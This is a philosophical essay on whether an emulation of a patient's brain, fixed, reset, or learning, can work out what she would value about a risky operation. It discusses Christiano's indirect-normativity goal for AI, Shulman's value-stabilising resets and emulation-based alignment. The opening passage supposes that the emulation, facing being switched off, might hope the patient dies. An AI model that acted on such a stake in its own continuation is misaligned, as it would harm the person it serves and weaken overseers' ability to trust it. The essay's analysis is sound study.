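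The emulation may also have a conflict of interest. If the hospital intends to switch it off once Ruth recovers, the emulation has a reason to hope that she doesn't. It might expect to inherit her house if she dies, or to gain her husband's affection. Hospitals let relatives decide, and relatives can have selfish motives too. But people may overlook the emulation's conflict because they assume that a copy of Ruth must want what is best for her.

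That assumption is wrong even if the copy is perfect. When Ruth thought "I want to live" on Monday, she meant herself, but when the emulation has the same thought on Friday, it means the emulation. Copying her self-interest exactly therefore makes the emulation care about itself rather than about her. Her love for her sister doesn't have this problem, since the sister is the same woman for both of them. The doctors should therefore ask the emulation what Ruth would choose, not what it wants, and they should settle its future beforehand so that it has nothing to gain from either answer. Lying to it about its future would be easier, but Bradley and Saad count systematic deception among the wrongs that an emulation's makers are likely to commit.

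An emulation of Ruth that felt no pain might remember hers and still sincerely decide that relief was not worth the small chance of dying in spinal surgery. To weigh the operation as Ruth would, it may have to feel the same pain. It would then be a second patient, whom the surgery could not help. The doctors could end its pain by changing a setting, but if they did so before it decided, it might answer like someone who had already recovered.

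## Whether a fixed emulation can work out what a person would value

If Ruth's emulation had months or years to think about the operation, she might trust its conclusion more than any she could reach herself in four days with a bad back.

It is unclear whether the emulation should be able to change during that time. If it can, it may drift until its conclusions are no longer Ruth's. Holding its synapses fixed, or restoring Monday's state every night, would limit the drift. But a mind that no argument can permanently change may be unable to reflect, in which case the safeguard would protect Ruth's values only by preventing the emulation from examining them.

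### Christiano's proposal

The best-known proposal for long reflection by an emulation comes from work on controlling AI. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify an exact goal for a powerful AI without first settling what is valuable. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving a machine a way to find out what to value, instead of a list of values. The proposal goes roughly like this:

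1. Build a mathematical model of one person's brain.
2. Describe an imaginary setting in which that person has centuries to think and a powerful computer to help her.
3. Suppose that she eventually settles on a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome a score.
4. Make the AI's goal to get U as high as possible.

Nobody would have to run the model. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to compute. The AI would have to estimate U as best it could. Christiano did not think this was an adequate way to control an AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

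Ruth's question is much smaller, since she needs scores for only two outcomes, having the operation and refusing it. But the proposal still bears on whether her emulation should change. An engineer might keep an emulation's synapses fixed to save computing power, but that saving doesn't matter here because the proposal uses the emulation only in a definition, and nobody has to run it.

The first step could still produce a fixed emulation by accident. In the original version, someone sits in a box, and the model is the simplest one that fits all the box's inputs and outputs. In a later discussion, *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano responds to the worry that a slightly wrong model of a mind would be useless. He says such a model would make bad predictions, so observations would quickly rule it out.

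That is true of errors that show up while the person is in the box. If Ruth spent an afternoon there, a model with constant synapses might fit nearly everything she said, and leaving out slow learning could make it simpler. A fixed emulation would then do the centuries of reflection, although nobody had chosen that. Christiano later decided that the box was unnecessary. He thought the more important idea was to find out what a person would actually do in a favourable environment, which he calls "explicit" extrapolation.

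### Centuries of thinking

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that every simplification in the model is also an ethical decision. For example, hunger makes people less generous and worse at analysis, so perhaps the modelled person should never be hungry. But knowing what hunger is like is part of what makes people care about others who are hungry, so perhaps she should get hungry but make no decisions until she has eaten. Some people also think best while walking, so the model may need a body that can walk.

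Someone has to decide how long the emulated person should reflect, and few people have useful intuitions about whether 200 years is better than 300. Someone also has to decide whether her synapses can change, which is probably a bigger decision.

She might spend those years alone. People often discover that a view is mistaken by defending it to somebody who disagrees, and a computer might be a poor substitute for that person. The designers could give her company, but members of a small community with no outside critics can talk one another into terrible ideas.

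Another difficulty is that someone who had been thinking about ethics for eighty years might get bored and settle on an answer just to be finished. A fixed emulation would avoid this because it would come to the problem fresh each time its current brain activity passed. But it also could not become absorbed in the problem, since that usually takes weeks of learning what is difficult about it.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) uses standard economics and other sciences to predict what a society of cheap emulations, or "ems", would be like. Hanson, an economist, argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt, become less flexible as experience fits them to particular surroundings. He expects that within a few centuries of experienced time, an em could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire.

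This is a forecast by analogy, since no brain has ever run for 200 years. If it is right, it matters much more for Christiano's proposal than for Ruth. Hanson's typical em runs a thousand times as fast as a human. At that speed, Ruth's emulation would live through about eleven years between Monday and Friday. To live through three centuries in that time, it would have to run about 27,000 times as fast as a human.

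If Hanson is right that experience makes minds less flexible, a fixed emulation would not age in this way, because experience would leave no lasting mark on it. It would be as open-minded after two hundred years as when it started, but it could be open to a new idea only for as long as it could keep that idea in mind.

The modelled person's values could also drift. After centuries in strange surroundings, she might conclude something that would horrify the woman who sat in the box. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* allows that her views could plausibly settle eventually, though where they settled could depend on the surroundings. If someone's views could have changed but have stopped changing, that is at least some evidence that she has dealt with the objections she knows about. A fixed emulation's lasting views are not evidence of this, because they would have been just as stable if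 it had never considered an objection.

### The case for starting again from a saved state

Hanson expects ems to do most of their work through "spurs", which are copies that an em makes for a short task and that end or retire when the task is over. Many of these tasks would take about an hour. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the original em learns nothing from the work. Hanson thinks ems would regard the end of a spur as choosing not to remember something, rather than as a death.

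A spur's synapses can change normally while it works, so it is like a reset emulation that runs only once. Ruth could use one to read a long study of spinal surgery and report the main findings, and she would lose little by forgetting the afternoon it took.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a more systematic version. Operators would save an emulation's state regularly and find the state in which it worked best. They would start a fresh copy from that state for every short job, then delete the copy before it became tired or bored. Shulman thinks this could multiply an emulation's output several times for jobs that take less than an hour.

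Shulman also sees it as a way to keep values stable. Operators could test a saved state exhaustively, then know that every copy would start with the same motives. If the copies agreed to deletion after a limited time, their values would have little chance to diverge. He imagines police and treaty inspectors who could never drift from their original principles.

This is a good argument for a guard or an inspector, whose values should be the same at the end of a shift as at the start. It is weaker for reflection, which is partly meant to find out whether Ruth's values should change. Shulman points out that the same technique could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime. Similarly, a reset would preserve Ruth's kindness along with any irrational fear of hospitals she had on Monday.

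A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* raises the possibility that competition for status leads many people to want their moral views frozen so that further reflection can't change them. Ruth might ask for a fixed emulation because she trusts her values, or because she is afraid of what she would find if she examined them.

For jobs that take longer than the best state lasts, Shulman suggests letting a copy learn the material and then saving a new state to copy from, instead of using strict resets. For Ruth, this would mean keeping some of the changes that reflection produced, and somebody would have to choose which ones.

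Hanson also describes a use for short-lived copies that depends on forgetting. Two ems each put a copy into a sealed "safe", where the copies can talk freely, and only one bit, a yes or a no, comes out. This lets an em with a secret show another em that she would agree if she knew it, without revealing it. Suppose a former patient would describe her operation only in complete confidence. A copy of Ruth could listen, answer "yes, have it" or "no, don't", and end, so that Ruth would learn what she would have concluded but not the reasons.

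### Why reflection usually has to leave a trace

The safe example works because one conversation is enough to reach an answer. Reflection on values usually takes many conversations, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

The philosopher John Rawls gave the standard description of this process in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People compare their general principles with their judgements about particular cases, and when the two conflict they revise whichever seems less secure. They repeat this until the principles and judgements fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium.

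Suppose the emulation notices that Ruth drives through snow every winter to see her sister, and works out that a few years of these drives carry about the same risk of death as the operation. She has never thought the drives reckless, so she should either worry more about them or worry less about the operation. After an hour's thought, the emulation decides that she has been too afraid of the operation.

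An emulation that can learn will probably find the operation a little less frightening the next day, and can then ask whether its other fears are exaggerated. A fixed emulation will still find the operation as dreadful as before and the snow as ordinary. It won't remember noticing the inconsistency, so it could rediscover it every day without its fears changing.

A fixed emulation can therefore work out what follows from the views Ruth already holds, and might do so very well, as long as the reasoning fits into one sitting. But the reasoning leaves no trace, so it cannot change a judgement the emulation makes later. The same limit prevents the emulation from carrying out long plans or continuing a life story.

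### Passing notes from one run to the next

An emulation that is repeatedly reset might avoid the problem by leaving notes for its next run. If each run lasts a day, the emulation could write down its conclusions in the evening. The operator would then restore its starting state, and the next run would begin by reading the notes.

Suppose the second surgeon puts the risk of death at 50 in 10,000, and the most Ruth would accept on Monday is 10 in 10,000. With unlimited time to read, think and talk to former patients, she would come to accept 100 in 10,000, and each day of reflection closes a fifth of the remaining gap. For an emulation that learns, the acceptable risk rises from 10 to 28 in 10,000 on the first day, because a fifth of 90 is 18. By the third evening it would accept about 54, so it would agree to the operation.

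The table gives the highest risk the reset emulation would accept, in deaths per 10,000 operations. This figure returns to 10 every night. How far it moves from 10 depends on how much of the change the notes can restore in the morning.

| Share of the change that carries over | First evening | Second evening | Third evening | Limit after many days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (an emulation that learns) | 28.0 | 42.4 | 53.9 | 100 |
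| Nine-tenths | 28.0 | 41.0 | 50.3 | 74.3 |
| Half | 28.0 | 35.2 | 38.1 | 40.0 |
| None | 28.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 |

If the notes restore half the change, the emulation never accepts the operation. Each reset takes it back to Monday, and the notes restore only half of everything it has gained since then, so it loses more each night as it progresses. At 40, it loses 15 overnight and gains 15 the next day, so it gets no further. In general, if the notes restore a fraction f of the change, the emulation gets at most 0.2 / (1 − 0.8f) of the way to Ruth's eventual view.

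These numbers are invented, and there may be no single view that Ruth would eventually reach. But they illustrate how small losses in the notes could add up to a large difference in the conclusion.

How much the notes restore depends on what changed the emulation's mind. They can preserve some reasons completely. Anyone with Ruth's intelligence can read "You have been comparing the operation with no risk at all, but your painkillers are risky too" in a few seconds and see the point. The notes can also include figures, calculations, and lists of arguments that turned out to be bad.

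A change in sensibility is harder to write down. After several weeks of listening to former patients, the emulation might no longer think of a wheelchair as the end of everything. It could write "a wheelchair is not as bad as you think", but Ruth had probably heard that before Monday, and it hadn't helped. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not learn any other way, and also change what they want. Paul would expect notes about such experiences to leave a lot out.

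Skills have a similar problem. By its twentieth conversation with a surgeon, the emulation might be good at noticing when he avoids a question. A note could list some warning signs, but the next run would have to learn to hear them while also following what he said.

The emulation might also become attached to a friend, Tom, whose operation went badly, and his company might gradually make the future seem less frightening. Its successor could read "you are fond of Tom" and be polite to him, but it would not miss him if he didn't call. If the friendship had made the risk seem bearable, the risk would seem unbearable again.

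The notes could contain only the instruction "accept up to 54", which the next run would have to take on trust. It would have some reason to do so, since the writer was another run of the same emulation. But it couldn't see why the conclusion was right, and an early mistake could last for ever. The next run might also suspect that someone had talked the writer into it, because from Monday's point of view a large change of heart can look much the same as successful manipulation.

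### Taking advice from a better-informed self

If Ruth's emulation learned for months and then advised her, she would be in much the same position as the reader of these notes. Philosophers were discussing this relationship long before anyone proposed using emulations. According to "ideal-advisor" theories, what is good for someone is what a better-informed version of her would want for her.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but does not know it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and reasons without mistakes. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

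Under the theory, Lonnie-Plus has to say what he would want if he were about to be in Lonnie's position, but he does not have to be thirsty himself. Ruth's advisor could likewise have lost her own fear of surgery and still take account of Ruth's terror.

A fixed emulation could handle Lonnie's case, because the useful fact fits in one sentence. It could not become a full Ruth-Plus, who would have to understand what life would be like after a successful operation, after a bad one, and after years without one. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel considers an advisor who lives through many possible lives, forgetting each one so that it doesn't spoil her experience of the next, and gets all the memories back at the end.

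Sobel's advisor is very like a reset emulation until that last step. The step is essential because somebody has to remember several lives to compare them. It is also the hardest to imagine, since a mind that suddenly acquired the memories of dozens of lives might be unable to advise anyone.

Connie Rosati raises a different problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). To take in all that information, someone might have to change so much that she would no longer be the person she was meant to advise. Ruth could then reasonably ask why this stranger's preferences should settle what is good for her, and the stranger's greater knowledge would not be a sufficient answer.

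Rosati's objection is serious against an advisor who has reflected for centuries, but much weaker against one who has had six months of reading and conversation. People often change their minds over six months and rarely think a stranger has taken over their decisions. A fixed emulation avoids the objection completely, but only because it never becomes much better informed than Ruth was on Monday.

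In *Constructivism and Wise Judgment*, Tiberius treats correct judgements about what we have most reason to do as the result of a process that we can follow. On a view like this, it would count in favour of the emulation's conclusion if Ruth could go through its reasons herself on Friday. She would then need written notes even if the emulation could remember everything. But she would have as much trouble as a reset emulation with anything the notes could not convey.

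### Emulation as a way to align an AI

A recent argument about AI alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what a person wants, gives emulations a larger role than Christiano did. Its premise is that a fast emulation of someone would be more capable than she is and still share most of her values. If so, it is possible in principle to align a more capable mind with a less capable one, at least for some people.

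Supporters suspect that emulating a person may be the only good way to work out what she would value. They think someone's values may be about as complicated as her mind, partly because so many of them refer to herself. Ruth, for example, wants to be able to kneel down and weed her garden, not just to have somebody do it for her. An AI that could work out what she would want in any new situation might therefore have to contain something close to a full emulation of her. On this view, an AI that learned about her by observation would be gradually uploading her.

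The person they want to copy is someone who learns, so they want the emulation to learn as she would rather than stay fixed. They accept the drawback that an emulation made from a single scan would tend to drift away from the original and would have to keep studying her to stay aligned.

Some uses of an emulation don't require it to learn. One suggestion is to run an emulation twenty seconds ahead of its original, so that it could warn her before she takes a step in her reasoning that she would soon regret. A fixed emulation could probably do this, since its neural activity should hold a thought for that long.

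Critics object that the argument depends on a disputed view about values. If there is a correct way to turn muddled feelings into settled preferences, an emulation may lack the ability or the interest to find it. If there isn't, all anyone can do is think until she makes up her mind, and an emulation is well placed to do that. Supporters reply that only some emulations would need to succeed, and that people could choose good philosophers for the first ones. Critics answer that good philosophers are unlikely to share everyone else's values. This dispute matters less for Ruth's operation, because she is asking only about her own life.

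The criticism most relevant to Ruth is that a copy living much faster than its original will soon drift from the original's values, since most people had different values ten years ago. Supporters say that we usually endorse how our values have changed. The critic replies that people naturally approve of the values they have now. A better test would be whether the earlier self would have approved of the change.

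Normally nobody can ask a person's earlier self whether she accepts a later change of mind, but a saved scan makes this possible. The hospital could let one copy of Ruth learn for six months, then start a fresh copy from Monday's scan and have the two talk. If the fresh copy accepted the first copy's reasons for changing her mind, Ruth would have more reason to trust the conclusion. A copy that starts from Monday's scan may therefore be more useful for checking the results of reflection than for reflecting.

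The check could fail in either direction. The fresh copy might reject a wise change that she would need the same six months to appreciate, or accept a bad one because nobody would know better than the older copy how to persuade her. Someone else would have to listen to the conversation and ask whether the older copy had left out anything that Monday's Ruth would have wanted to know.
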